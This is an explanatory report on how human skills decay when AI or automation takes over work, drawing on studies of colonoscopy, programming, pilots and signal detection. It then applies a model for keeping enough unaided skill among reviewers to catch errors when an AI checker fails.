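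A first attempt after a long gap measures what a person can do immediately, which may be much less than what they still know. Psychologists have proposed that disuse weakens the memory of a skill, or that skills learned since make it harder to retrieve. Under either explanation, part of the skill can survive and doesn't have to be relearned. A reviewer who has forgotten how the billing code works may still know how to trace a calculation through a program and what a good test looks like, and would only have to relearn the details of that code.

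An organisation may care about how well a reviewer does on the first attempt after a break, how long the reviewer takes to recover the skill, or both. If the model fails without warning and an urgent repair is waiting, the reviewer's first verdict matters. If the company can plan a week ahead for people to take over from the model, a reviewer who needs a day to get back into the work may be adequate.

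Many experiments don't separate the skill people retained from what they relearned during the test. Tatel gives the example of a golfer who takes ten putts after a long break. The first misses by more than two feet, and the other nine stop within six inches of the hole. The average over all ten looks good, but it mostly reflects what the golfer relearned during the test. Tatel used only the first attempt when a study reported it separately, but many studies did not.

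The data show signs of this problem, since people did better after the gap than before it in 378 of the 1,352 results. Most of these gaps lasted a week or less, so the second test may have continued the training. But in 122 results, people apparently improved after more than a week without regular use. Tatel suggests relearning during the test, trade-offs between speed and accuracy, and unreported practice as explanations. If these explanations are right, the loss on a first attempt is larger than the published rates.

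*Resolving problems with the skill retention literature* (2024) reports an experiment in which 150 participants learned four tasks, including two versions of air traffic control, and returned after a month. Different ways of measuring and analysing their performance led to biased conclusions about decay, especially because participants were relearning the tasks while being tested. A sensible precaution for the review desk would be to score the first few changes separately and withhold the right answers until the end of the test.

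### Turning a half-life into a refresher interval

To choose a refresher interval, an organisation needs to decide how much of the trained skill it is willing to lose and estimate when people will have lost that much. The simplest method assumes exponential decay, in which people lose the same proportion of what remains in each month. If half the gain disappears in $H$ months, the fraction left after $t$ months is

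$$q(t)=2^{-t/H}$$

and the longest gap that keeps the fraction above a chosen level $q$ is

$$t=H\,\log_2(1/q)$$

With the 6.5-month half-life for accuracy, people keep 90% of the gain for about one month and 80% for about two. The other half-lives allow longer gaps in practice.

| Share of the gain to keep | Accuracy (6.5 months) | Mixed scores (11 months) | Speed (13 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
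| 90% | 1.0 month | 1.7 months | 2.0 months |
| 80% | 2.1 months | 3.5 months | 4.2 months |
| 70% | 3.3 months | 5.7 months | 6.7 months |

The percentages are shares of the improvement from training, not of the score. Suppose someone with no experience of the desk's work would get 30% of routine changes wrong. A practised reviewer gets 4% wrong, so training and practice have removed 26 percentage points of error. A reviewer who has slipped to 10% has kept 20 of those 26 points, or 77% of the improvement. With a half-life of 6.5 months, the slip from 4% to 10% takes about two and a half months.

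The exponential curve is an added assumption. Tatel fitted a straight line, and the two differ most over the short gaps that matter for a refresher schedule. The line starts with a loss of 0.25 standard deviations, about a sixth of the average gain, before any time has passed. On the line, 78% of the gain remains after one month and 73% after two, compared with 90% and 80% on the curve. If the line is right, the desk's reviewers would reach a 10% error rate in just over a month.

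Neither shape is certain. The initial drop of 0.25 might reflect rapid early forgetting, or just the difference between the last attempt in a long training session and a cold start on another day. Tatel also tried curved functions, which fitted the accuracy data better, but rejected them because they implied that people regained skill at some point during the gap. The straight line is implausible too, since it implies that people lose the entire gain in accuracy after about 16 months and then become worse than beginners. The choice between the line and the curve matters a great deal for monthly refreshers, but little for gaps of around six months, where both give nearly the same answer.

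### Applying the estimates to experienced overseers

Tatel defined a procedural skill as a learned action with a physical component, and excluded tasks that people could complete by speaking or by choosing an answer on a test. Most oversight work falls outside that definition. A radiologist mainly has to recognize that a shadow is abnormal, and a code reviewer mainly has to work out what a change will do. The 1998 meta-analysis included cognitive tasks, but it had little data on long gaps in practice, and many of the tasks were artificial.

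Most of the evidence also concerns people who had only recently learned the task. Training usually ends before learners can do a task with little effort or attention, whereas a reviewer with ten years' experience may already have reached that stage. Experience could make the skill fade more slowly, but it also gives the reviewer more to lose. An experienced reviewer may know things no short course teaches, such as which parts of the program tend to break when somebody edits the billing code.

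There is less research on working professionals. Tatel cites studies in which surgical trainees returning from research posts thought their technical skills had declined, and their supervisors thought so too. Military physicians returning from deployment lacked confidence in procedures they had rarely performed while away. These findings are based on opinions rather than tests of skill. In a study that tested people, only 5% of medical students passed an assessment in first aid and basic life support two years after qualifying in it. But they were beginners, and the pass rate doesn't show whether the others narrowly failed or had forgotten nearly everything.

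A half-life of 6.5 months is therefore reasonable for scheduling a first test, but not for setting a permanent rule. The company could have some reviewers stop judging routine changes for three months and then measure their unaided skill. If they have kept 90% of the gain, the formula implies a half-life of about 20 months, and they could go about six months before falling to 80%. A different group, tested after six months, should then have about 81% of the gain left. If that group has much less, the curve is wrong for this work and the company should shorten the interval.

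## Judging whether automation erodes skill and whether manual work restores it

Practice routing assumes that working with automation lowers people's unaided skill and that manual work maintains or restores it. These claims need separate evidence. For example, a doctor who relies on AI might get worse at working without it and not improve with a few unaided cases a week.

Studies of people who stopped doing a task altogether can't settle whether automation erodes skill or whether manual work restores it, because people who work with automation still do part of the task. They may lose skill only in the part the machine has taken over, or they may lose none.

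### Colonoscopy before and after AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Higher rates reduce patients' risk of later developing bowel cancer and dying of it. AI detection systems analyse the live video and draw a box around anything that looks like a growth.

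In 2025, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that introduced such a system. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after it, when AI was in routine use for other patients. The 19 experienced doctors in the study found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after it. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, the 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the association remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors. The review found no other direct evidence of doctors losing skill after exposure to AI.

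The study was observational, with no random assignment of AI, so the review lists three other possible explanations: a trend over time, seasonal variation and a change in case mix (the kinds of patient the doctors examined). Case mix matters a great deal in colonoscopy. In a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 56% of patients under surveillance for earlier polyps or cancer, but in only 30% of patients who came because of symptoms. If the Polish patients resembled these, symptom patients would have had to replace surveillance patients in about 22 of every 100 examinations to lower detection by six percentage points. Somebody would probably have noticed a shift that large, but several smaller changes could add up, and statistical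 adjustment can only correct for recorded differences.

The journal printed several letters about the study in December 2025. In one, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept the drop but interpret it more mildly. Doctors who can count on AI to point out growths may spend less effort scanning each frame and more exposing the whole lining of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong. To preserve those abilities, they recommend periods of routine work or simulation with the AI switched off, which is close to practice routing. They cite no test of whether this works.

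In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov suggest a possible cause. In an eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues, doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the bowel lining when AI was on, and the doctors mistook normal tissue for polyps more often. Levartovsky and Kopylov infer that doctors start waiting for the AI's box instead of searching systematically. This habit could carry over to examinations without AI, but the study doesn't show that it does.

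Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied in the same issue. They called their work "hypothesis-generating" and said the field needs rigorous trials that account carefully for control conditions and changes over time to find out whether the effect is real. They also repeated a warning about the randomised trials that favour AI. If doctors in those trials get worse at unaided examinations because they use AI for other patients, the control group's results will be too low and the AI will look more useful than it is.

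The Norwegian trial, which Mori also co-authored, found no such loss. Pedersen and colleagues followed 13 doctors before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. Six had performed more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and the other seven between 100 and 1,000. The table shows how often doctors found an adenoma in the Polish study and a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in the Norwegian one.

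| | Poland, experienced | Norway, experienced | Norway, less experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| With AI | not part of the comparison | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| Without AI, while using it for other patients | 22.4% | not measured | not measured |
| Without AI, after its removal | not measured | 27.2% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group's results differed significantly between the first phase and the last. Of the six experienced doctors, three got better and three got worse, but with so few doctors the trial could have missed a real loss. The confidence interval for their results includes both a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the drop in Poland, and a rise to about 31%.

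The two studies also measured skill at different moments. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors had gone back to working entirely without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may disappear some time after the AI is removed. The Norwegian doctors may also have relearned during the last phase itself. The experienced ones performed an average of 174 examinations each in that phase, so poor performance in the first 20 would barely change the overall result. Everyone went through the phases in the same order, so ordinary gains in experience could also have hidden a loss of skill, particularly among the less experienced doctors, whose last phase came on average nearly a year and a half after their first.

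A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which Pedersen and colleagues discuss, also found that unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced. It has the same problem with time. For experienced doctors, one observational study found a loss, while a small trial and a long observational study did not. An organisation should take the possibility of a loss seriously without treating six percentage points as an established figure.

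Even if the doctors in Poland did lose skill, the finding would not apply directly to the software desk. The doctors still had plenty of colonoscopies to perform, but a machine prompted them during some of the procedures. A deferral rule instead removes whole cases, and the reviewers judge the remaining 30 changes a day without seeing the model's verdict. They could lose skill from having too few cases without getting into the habit of waiting for a prompt.

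### Failing to learn a skill in the first place

The Polish doctors were already skilled, but several of the best-known experiments on AI and skill involve people who were still learning. A low score at the end of those experiments shows a failure to learn rather than a loss of skill.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned 52 programmers to complete two tasks with or without an AI assistant. The tasks used Trio, a code library for programs that do several things at once, which none of the participants had used before. Participants had up to 35 minutes for the tasks and then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant scored an average of 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, which Shen and Tamkin report as a 17% difference, and did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

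The gap was widest on questions about debugging (finding and explaining faults in code). People with the assistant ran into a median of one error during the tasks, compared with three for those without it. Shen and Tamkin think those without it learned largely by working through their errors. If so, an assistant that prevents errors also removes the practice that teaches people to recognise them, which is a large part of a reviewer's job.

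Quiz scores also varied with how people used the assistant. The four participants who let it write all their code averaged 39%. The seven who asked it only about concepts and fixed their own errors averaged 65%. The two who had it generate code and then questioned it until they understood the result averaged 86%. These groups are tiny. Participants also chose their own approach, so the more curious or capable ones may have asked better questions.

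More than half of the participants had been programming for at least seven years, and the group without AI did better on average at every level of experience. This suggests that experienced people who use AI can fail to learn something new as easily as beginners, although the experiment doesn't show that AI eroded what they already knew about programming. Overseers need to keep learning because their work keeps changing. If the software company adopts a new payments library and the model handles nearly every change that uses it, the reviewers may never learn how it tends to fail. They would then need teaching, because a refresher can't bring back something they never knew. However, the experimental session took only about an hour, and nobody's job depended on learning Trio.

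Schoolchildren have shown a similar pattern over a longer period. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly a thousand high-school students one of three kinds of help with mathematics practice: an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4, a version designed to protect learning by giving hints, or, for the control group, only the usual notes and textbook. Compared with the control group, students with the ordinary interface had 48% higher practice grades but did 17% worse in a later exam without AI. Bastani and colleagues conclude that these students had used GPT-4 as a crutch.

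The version with hints largely avoided the harm. It raised practice grades by 127%, and students who used it then scored about the same in the exam as the control group, which had practised with a textbook, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where several of the researchers work. Assisted work can therefore be a misleading measure of skill. A manager who looked only at practice grades would have seen large gains in both AI groups, even though neither outperformed the control group in the exam.

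Experiments this short can't show what years of practising with AI do. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, studied this using the records of 10,419 people who used Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, between 2018 and 2025. The records don't show who used AI, so Yao looked for signs of it in how people practised. Someone who pastes in generated code should solve more problems at the first attempt, need fewer attempts per problem and make fewer quick retries after a failure. Yao combined these three measures into one score.

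Among most users, a person whose score was one standard deviation higher after the release of ChatGPT gained about 18 fewer rating points, a shortfall equal to 6% of the average gain. Yao found no clear link between score and improvement among people who had reached either of two elite contests, one for university teams and one for school pupils. Both contests ban AI and require entrants to qualify. Among recent entrants who reached the university contest, those whose practice had shifted furthest towards the AI-like pattern tended to be on higher-scoring teams. Yao's explanation is that the qualifying rounds screen out people who let AI replace their practice and leave those who use it to practise better.

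This explanation fits the results, but they are correlational and rather fragile. The practice pattern did not change abruptly when ChatGPT came out, and the difference between older and newer users was greatest on hard problems, where AI should have helped least. The measure may therefore reflect a gradual change in how people practise, whatever its cause. The contrast between ordinary users and contest entrants was barely statistically significant, and Yao calls it suggestive because it depends partly on which people stopped using the platform. The finding about the university contest comes from 67 people. Yao uses skill "erosion" to mean that people did not form a skill, not that they lost one they already had.

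### People who kept what they learned with a machine

In other studies, several of which Yao summarises, people did as well or better without a machine after working with one. In one of these, by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, call-centre workers used an AI assistant to help them answer customers. When the assistant was down, they still handled chats faster than they had before they started using it. They seem to have learned something from it that they could use alone.

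In a three-month experiment, Autor and colleagues gave practising patent lawyers an AI tool, then set them a task without it. The senior lawyers outperformed the control group. The junior lawyers were no better on average, but more of them did very well and more did badly, which the researchers take to mean that the tool sped up learning for some and replaced it for others. Because this was an experiment with professionals, it is stronger evidence on this point than the call-centre outages, and it is evidence against the view that using AI makes everybody worse.

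Gaessler and Piezunka found that training with chess computers raised players' ratings by about 11 points a year, with most of the gain going to weaker players. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors in Kraków who had learned colonoscopy with AI detection to doctors who had learned without it. The AI-trained doctors later did better on measures of quality. But the study was retrospective and covered only six doctors, who may have differed in much more than how they learned.

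Teachers had the same argument about pocket calculators. In 1986, Hembree and Dessart combined the results of 79 studies and found that using calculators alongside ordinary teaching generally improved the average pupil's pencil-and-paper skills, except in fourth grade (age nine or ten), where sustained use seemed to hinder basic skills. Calculators are a limited precedent for AI because a pupil using one still has to work out which calculation a problem needs, and a language model can do that step too.

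The studies are easier to reconcile if the effect depends on which part of the work the machine does. A chess computer replaces an opponent, and the player still has to find the moves. The students who did worse in the mathematics exam could ask GPT-4 for the answers they needed to practise working out. Unaided skill seems to suffer when the machine does the thinking a person would otherwise have learned from. The evidence for this is fairly good for learners but much thinner for people who already have a skill, and the longest experience with skilled people comes from aviation.

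### Which flying skills survive automation

Airline pilots resemble people working under a deferral rule more closely than doctors do, because cockpit automation takes over whole tasks. An autopilot works the controls, and a flight management computer follows the route, calculates when the aircraft will reach each point and moves on to the next leg. The pilots are supposed to check the computer's work as it goes.

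In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 active Boeing 747-400 pilots in a full simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft. The researchers switched off different parts of the automation and counted errors large enough to matter in service, such as straying more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude.

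The pilots could still handle the aircraft, though only two of the 16 said they even sometimes practised with all the automatic guidance off. When the pilots flew an arrival without that guidance, they went off course on one of 48 assignments and missed the altitude on five. When the autopilot was flying, the aircraft never went off course and missed the altitude once. These differences were not statistically significant.

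The pilots did much worse at navigation. All 16 had trained thoroughly in navigating by radio beacons without the flight computer, but none had practised it lately. Nearly all could still tune the equipment and reach the beacon. After that, four failed to set the course for the final approach, three descended below the minimum permitted altitude and six flew the wrong heading after breaking off the landing. Only one pilot completed the whole exercise without an error. The pilots mainly failed to keep track of where the aircraft was and what had to happen next, which the computer normally does.

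The researchers also secretly disabled the warnings for some instruments and then introduced faults in them. The pilots almost always noticed that something was wrong, but 12 of the 16 kept following a faulty altimeter until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude, even though other altimeters in the cockpit were working. About a third did not visibly check those other altimeters. An overseer who flags a suspicious change but can't work out what is wrong with it would be in a similar position.

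Overseers do mostly cognitive work, so the loss of navigation skill matters more for them than the survival of manual control. Most of the pilots could no longer do the navigation themselves, despite having spent years supervising the computer that did it. Casner and colleagues suspect that keeping the skill depends on how closely a pilot follows along while the computer navigates. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the simulated flights made more navigation errors, and mind-wandering accounted for about 30% of the variation in errors between pilots. But easily distracted pilots may make more errors during a test even if their underlying skill hasn't declined.

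The study found that the pilots were poor at tasks the computer had taken over. Automation is a likely reason, but the study has no earlier test of the same pilots, so it can't show how good they used to be.

Comparisons between pilots with more and less recent practice bear on the second claim, that manual work maintains skill. Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) found that airline pilots' manual handling was related to how much they had flown recently. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) found that long-haul pilots, who make far fewer take-offs and landings than short-haul pilots, flew a manual approach less precisely than they did. Budzyń and his co-authors cite this study in their reply as a parallel to their result.

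Both findings fit the case for practice routing, but both are correlational. Nobody randomly assigned pilots to short or long routes, and the two groups may also differ in age and the aircraft they fly. Pilots who enjoy flying by hand may do more of it and be better at it to begin with. Regulators have nonetheless long required pilots to have flown recently, partly because of earlier research on forgetting.

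Casner and colleagues found less evidence that practice helped. Recent practice had no significant association with how well pilots flew the arrival or the approach by hand. Seven of the 16 pilots said that their airline's regular training at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings, and those seven did no better than the rest on any of the three faults. With so few pilots, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Casner and colleagues suggest that the training may not have helped because airlines rehearse a few familiar failures, so pilots learn to handle those but not unfamiliar ones. A review desk could make the same mistake by sending its reviewers 50 nearly identical changes a day.

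### Handing a task back for ten minutes

Practice routing assumes that people who get a task back for a while will oversee the automation better afterwards. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested almost exactly this in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (1996). In three 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation, participants kept a target on track and managed fuel by hand while an automated system handled the engine gauges. They were also supposed to notice the automation's occasional failures.

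In the middle of the second session, one group took over the engine task for ten minutes and then gave it back to the automation. In a second group, only people who had been missing too many failures took it over, and the control groups never did. Everybody was poor at spotting failures during the first 40 minutes. After the ten minutes of manual work, both groups given manual work detected significantly more failures for the rest of the experiment.

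Because the researchers decided who would get the task back, this is much better evidence of cause and effect than the comparisons between pilots. The mathematical model by Huang and colleagues left open whether doing a task helps people notice errors in it, and in this study it did.

The result does not yet justify practice routing. Nobody loses a skill in 40 minutes, so the manual work can't have restored one. More likely it made people more alert or reminded them what a failing engine looked like. If so, manual work would help a tired reviewer more than one who has forgotten how the billing code works. Watching gauges is also a far simpler job than reviewing code, and the researchers tracked the effect for at most 40 minutes after the manual period. Reviewers would need a short manual spell in every shift if the benefit fades by the next morning, but something closer to an annual course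 if it lasts for months.

The Polish colonoscopy study is also weak evidence that unaided cases may not be enough by themselves to maintain skill. In the three months after AI was introduced, doctors performed 648 examinations without it, or about 11 a month each. If the fall in detection was genuine, it happened despite this practice. One speculative explanation is that doctors who switch back and forth keep waiting for a prompt even when the AI is off. If so, a longer stretch without AI would do more good than the same number of cases scattered through the week. This fits with the Norwegian doctors, who went back to working entirely without AI and performed about as well as they had at the start.

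The Norwegian trial can't confirm that manual work restores skill. It had no group that kept using the AI, so we don't know whether the doctors regained a lost skill or had never lost it. Parasuraman and colleagues had a comparison group, but they studied simple automation over an hour and a half. None of these studies gave some professionals extra cases that a modern AI system could have handled, gave others no extra cases, and compared the two groups' unaided skill months later.

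This gives the software company reason to try the 50 extra changes a day, but not to assume they will help. Each reviewer already judges five deferred changes a day without help, or roughly 100 a month, which is far more unaided practice than the Polish doctors got. That may be enough to maintain their skills. If it isn't, the deferred changes are probably too unlike the other 970, and the company would gain more from varying the practice cases than from adding to them.

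## Setting the level of unaided skill to maintain

The software company has to define "competent" before it can tell whether 100 unaided reviews a month keep its reviewers competent. In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), the economist Li Gan and Eric Gan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, propose a numerical definition. They consider people who normally look for errors in work with the help of an automated checker. Their method combines a standard measure of how well people detect errors with a calculation of how long that ability has to last once the checker stops working.

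### Measuring how well people detect errors

The share of changes a reviewer gets wrong combines two different mistakes, approving unsafe changes and rejecting safe ones. If 5% of the changes at the desk are unsafe, a reviewer who approved everything would be wrong 5% of the time, close to the practised reviewer's 4%, but would never catch an unsafe change.

It is better to record two rates. The detection rate is the share of unsafe changes that the reviewer rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe changes that the reviewer rejects by mistake. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study the senses, combines them. It assumes that each change gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Unsafe changes give more evidence on average, but the two kinds overlap. The reviewer rejects a change when the evidence passes a threshold, called the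 criterion. The reviewer's skill is the distance between the average evidence from unsafe changes and the average from safe ones, measured in standard deviations. This distance is called sensitivity and written $d'$ (a different quantity from the $d$ used for skill decay):

$$d'=z(\text{detection rate})-z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that $z(50\%)=0$ and $z(5\%)=-1.645$. A reviewer who catches 50% of unsafe changes and wrongly rejects 5% of safe ones has a $d'$ of 1.645. Another who catches 79% but wrongly rejects 20% has almost exactly the same $d'$, because this reviewer is about equally skilled but rejects changes more readily.

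A falling detection rate is therefore ambiguous, as Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) explain in *Beyond detection rate*, a paper on people who watch for rare events. If sensitivity declines, people catch less and raise more false alarms. If they only become more reluctant to report a problem, detections and false alarms both fall. When false alarms are already close to zero, researchers can't tell the two causes apart. Similarly, the adenoma detection rate in the Polish colonoscopy study can't show by itself whether doctors saw less or dismissed more of what they saw.

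Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, recommend the same framework for people who oversee AI. They add that it works for unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones, but only after somebody has chosen a standard of fairness, because without one nobody can say which outputs were errors.

### From a named error to a required level

The first step in Gan and Gan's procedure is to name the error that people must catch. The software company might choose billing code changes that charge customers the wrong amount. Overseers with different duties need different targets. In a hiring example from *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a manager judges whether the AI's assessment of each applicant is fit to use, while a technician monitors whether the system's overall test scores stay within set limits. Practice at the manager's task would not maintain the skill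 the technician needs.

The company then asks what evidence would remain if it lost the checker. Simple tests might still run, and a second AI model might take over, but that model could be down too. Xinhua reported in *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages on September 3, 2026, and that some Grok services were down for about three and a half hours. Nobody has confirmed a common cause. Walker noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* (2026) that individual outages are common but three at once is unusual. A company that paid for two of these providers, one as a backup, might have had neither that morning.

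A checker can also fail without going offline. Gan and Gan note that code can compile even when a scanner has failed to analyse it, so work can carry on unchecked. The work may also come to differ from the cases used to validate the checker. Reviewers would then face unfamiliar cases too, so their skill at familiar ones would be the wrong thing to measure.

The last step is to calculate how much skill people need, given the evidence that remains, and how long it has to last. Gan and Gan measure skill by the square of $d'$, because the squares from independent sources of evidence add up. If $D$ is the detection rate the company requires and $F$ is the false-alarm rate it will tolerate, the required skill is

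$$K^*=\big[z(D)-z(F)\big]^2-b-g$$

where $b$ is the squared $d'$ of people without training in the task and $g$ is the squared $d'$ of any checker that still works. If the result is zero or less, the company needs no specialist skill for this error.

Suppose the company wants reviewers to catch 90% of billing errors while wrongly rejecting 5% of sound changes. The required $d'$ is $1.282+1.645$, or 2.926 using unrounded values, and its square is 8.56. Gan and Gan assume that untrained people have a squared $d'$ of 0.25, and subtracting this gives a required skill of 8.31 with no backup checker. A backup with a $d'$ of 2, which would catch about 64% of these errors alone, would reduce the requirement to 4.31. This holds only if the backup's mistakes are independent of the reviewers' mistakes. Gan and Gan give an example where they are not, in which a reviewer and a second model both rely on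 the same faulty reference material.

The resulting number measures only whether a reviewer can detect the fault, not whether they can repair the billing code or finish in time. A company worried about both billing errors and security holes would need a separate number for each.

### Why a better checker can leave a weaker reserve

The skill reserve is the unaided skill an organisation keeps for times when the AI is wrong or unavailable. Gan and Gan show, and illustrate with a simulation, that a company with an excellent checker can have a smaller reserve than one with a weaker checker. A better checker therefore doesn't necessarily make a company safer in every respect.

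People in the simulated organisation lose 15% of their skill each period. The organisation can maintain skill by having them do some routine work by hand or by paying for separate training. Both cost money, and the organisation also pays for all the harm from missed errors. It chooses the combination with the lowest expected total cost. Gan and Gan ran the simulation with three checkers of different quality. They let each organisation run with a working checker for a long time until it settled, then removed the checker. The false-alarm rate stayed at 5% throughout.

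| | Weakest checker | Middle checker | Best checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine work kept for practice | 100% | 31% | 0% |
| Errors detected while the checker works | 86.8% | 91.1% | 99.3% |
| Errors detected when it first fails | 75.0% | 50.0% | 21.5% |
| One period later | 75.6% | 56.7% | 36.2% |
| Ten periods later | 77.8% | 74.6% | 71.5% |

With the best checker, the organisation keeps no routine practice and only a little training. When the checker fails, staff catch 21.5% of errors, not far above the 12.6% that untrained people would catch. Their catch rate then rises because the organisation starts rebuilding skill at once.

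The organisation in the simulation foresees the loss of skill and accepts it, because skill adds little while a good checker is working. Under Gan and Gan's formula, raising people's skill from the lowest level in the simulation to the highest would lift detection from 53% to 87% with the weakest checker in operation, but only from 99.3% to 99.9% with the best. Skill would be just as valuable as before during a failure, but the organisation weights that benefit by the chance of a failure. At the old level of investment, the last bit of practice is no longer worth the resources it takes.

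Gan and Gan's result is no reason to refuse a better checker, because total expected cost still falls as the checker improves. For organisations that start with the same skill, the cost per period drops from 1.835 with the weakest checker to 0.701 with the best, in the simulation's arbitrary units. Over a long history that includes periods when the checker works and periods when it fails, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weakest. During failures alone, the organisation with the best checker misses more errors, 41.3% compared with 23.0%.

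The result depends on several conditions:

- People's skill must add information while the checker is working. If people matter only when the AI fails, as in a model by Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, a better working checker does not by itself make their skill less valuable.
- Extra evidence must have diminishing returns. In Gan and Gan's model this is always true when the tolerated false-alarm rate is above 2.28%. Below that rate, a better checker can make skill more valuable in some cases where detection is under 50%. The result still holds if the working checker, helped only by the basic evidence available without specialist skill, catches at least half of the errors.
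- The evidence from people and the checker must be independent. Some tools instead make an expert's interpretation more valuable, and the organisation might then keep more skill.

The software desk only partly meets the first condition. On changes that the model decides alone, the reviewers' skill adds nothing as long as the model works. Gan and Gan's argument applies more directly to a team whose members judge every change with a checker's help. At the desk, the main threat to the reserve is still that reviewers lose practice as the model defers fewer changes to them.

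The proof covers only the direction of the effect, in a simpler version of the decision that looks one period ahead. The percentages come from the simulation. Gan and Gan chose its inputs rather than estimating them from a real organisation, including the 15% loss of skill, the quality of the checkers, the costs of practice and training, and the harm from a missed error. A "period" has no fixed length. The simulated checker is unavailable 20% of the time, much more than most companies would tolerate from a supplier. Rarer failures would give a cost-minimising organisation even less reason to keep a reserve.

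### Skill that has to last until help arrives

A plan to retrain reviewers once the model fails can work only if their existing skill lasts until the retraining takes effect.

Gan and Gan work through an example with a required skill level of 1. People lose 10% of their skill each period, and new training takes four periods to have an effect. If the checker fails in period 0 and training starts then, existing skill must cover the decisions in periods 0 through 3.

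| Period | Skill when starting at 1 | Skill when starting at 1.372 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.372 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 1.235 |
| 2 | 0.810 | 1.111 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 1.000 |

Skill declines three times between period 0 and period 3, so the starting level has to be $1/0.9^3$, or about 1.372. In general, if a fraction $q$ of skill survives each period and new training first counts after $L$ periods, the organisation needs a starting level of

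$$K_0\ge \frac{K^*}{q^{\,L-1}}$$

Training that is already under way reduces the starting skill required. If a course begun earlier will add 0.2 in period 2, the organisation could start at 1.125. Its skill would fall to about 1.01 in period 1, rise to 1.11 when the course takes effect and reach 1 in period 3. A course that finished in period 4 would not help with the earlier decisions.

The same calculation applies to the billing target. If reviewers lose 10% of their skill a month and new training takes four months to take effect, they need a starting skill level of 11.4 to stay at or above the required 8.31. They would have to catch 96% of billing errors at the beginning of the failure to still catch 90% in the last month before the training takes effect.

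The 10% loss and the four-period wait are hypothetical. If a period is a month, losing 10% each time gives a half-life of about 6.6 months. Tatel and Ackerman's estimate of 6.5 months for accuracy is close only by coincidence, and it measures something different. Gan and Gan's loss applies to the square of $d'$, so a 10% loss of skill in their units is only about a 5% loss in $d'$ when untrained people detect very little.

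The wait also depends on who needs the training. Gan and Gan suggest using the time trainees take to become competent. They consider this a cautious estimate because trainees can start to help before then. Reviewers who are only out of practice should need less time, since people usually recover an old skill faster than they first learned it. If judging changes by hand during the failure maintains their skill, the company needs an even smaller buffer.

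The buffer is for failures that last months. The company might discover, for example, that the model is unreliable on a new payments library and have to stop using it for those changes until somebody builds a replacement. The buffer doesn't matter in an outage like the one in September 2026, which lasted three and a half hours. Nobody loses measurable skill in that time, and no training could finish, so the reviewers only need to be at the required level when the outage starts.

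### Guaranteeing a minimum or minimising expected cost

An organisation that minimises expected cost weights the harm from a failure by the probability of that failure. An organisation can instead set a detection floor, a minimum detection rate its people must be able to achieve if the checker fails, however unlikely such a failure is.

Gan and Gan calculated the cost of a skill floor of 50%. The floor adds no cost with the weakest and middle checkers, because the cost-minimising organisation already has enough skill. With the best checker, it adds 0.106 per period, or about 15% of the organisation's total cost. Under the simulation's assumptions, the cheapest way to maintain that much skill with the best checker includes doing about 31% of routine work by hand, the same share as with the middle checker.

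The floor raises the best checker's total cost from 0.701 to 0.807 per period, still well below the middle checker's 1.203 without any binding requirement. In this simulation, an organisation can therefore adopt the best checker, spend part of the savings on skill, and do better on both expected cost and readiness. Real costs could change this result, particularly if practice is expensive or the floor is much higher than 50%.

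A floor has a practical advantage when failures are rare, because minimising expected cost requires the company to estimate how often the model will fail and for how long, and its own history may include only one or two failures. Average uptime is not enough for this, because the length of failures also affects the value of skill. In the simulation, a failure has an 88% chance of continuing into the next period, so failures last about eight periods on average. Compared with failures that start and stop at random with the same overall frequency, these long failures make the first unit of skill less valuable while the checker works and more valuable once it has failed. The cost-minimising organisation therefore has a stronger reason to rebuild skill after a failure has started, when new training may come too late to help with the first decisions.

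A floor also protects the company if errors are more common when the checker fails. For example, a faulty software update might disable the checker and introduce billing errors at the same time. An estimate of expected cost that assumes a steady error rate would then lead to too small a reserve. The floor sets the chance of catching each error, so it doesn't depend on when errors occur.

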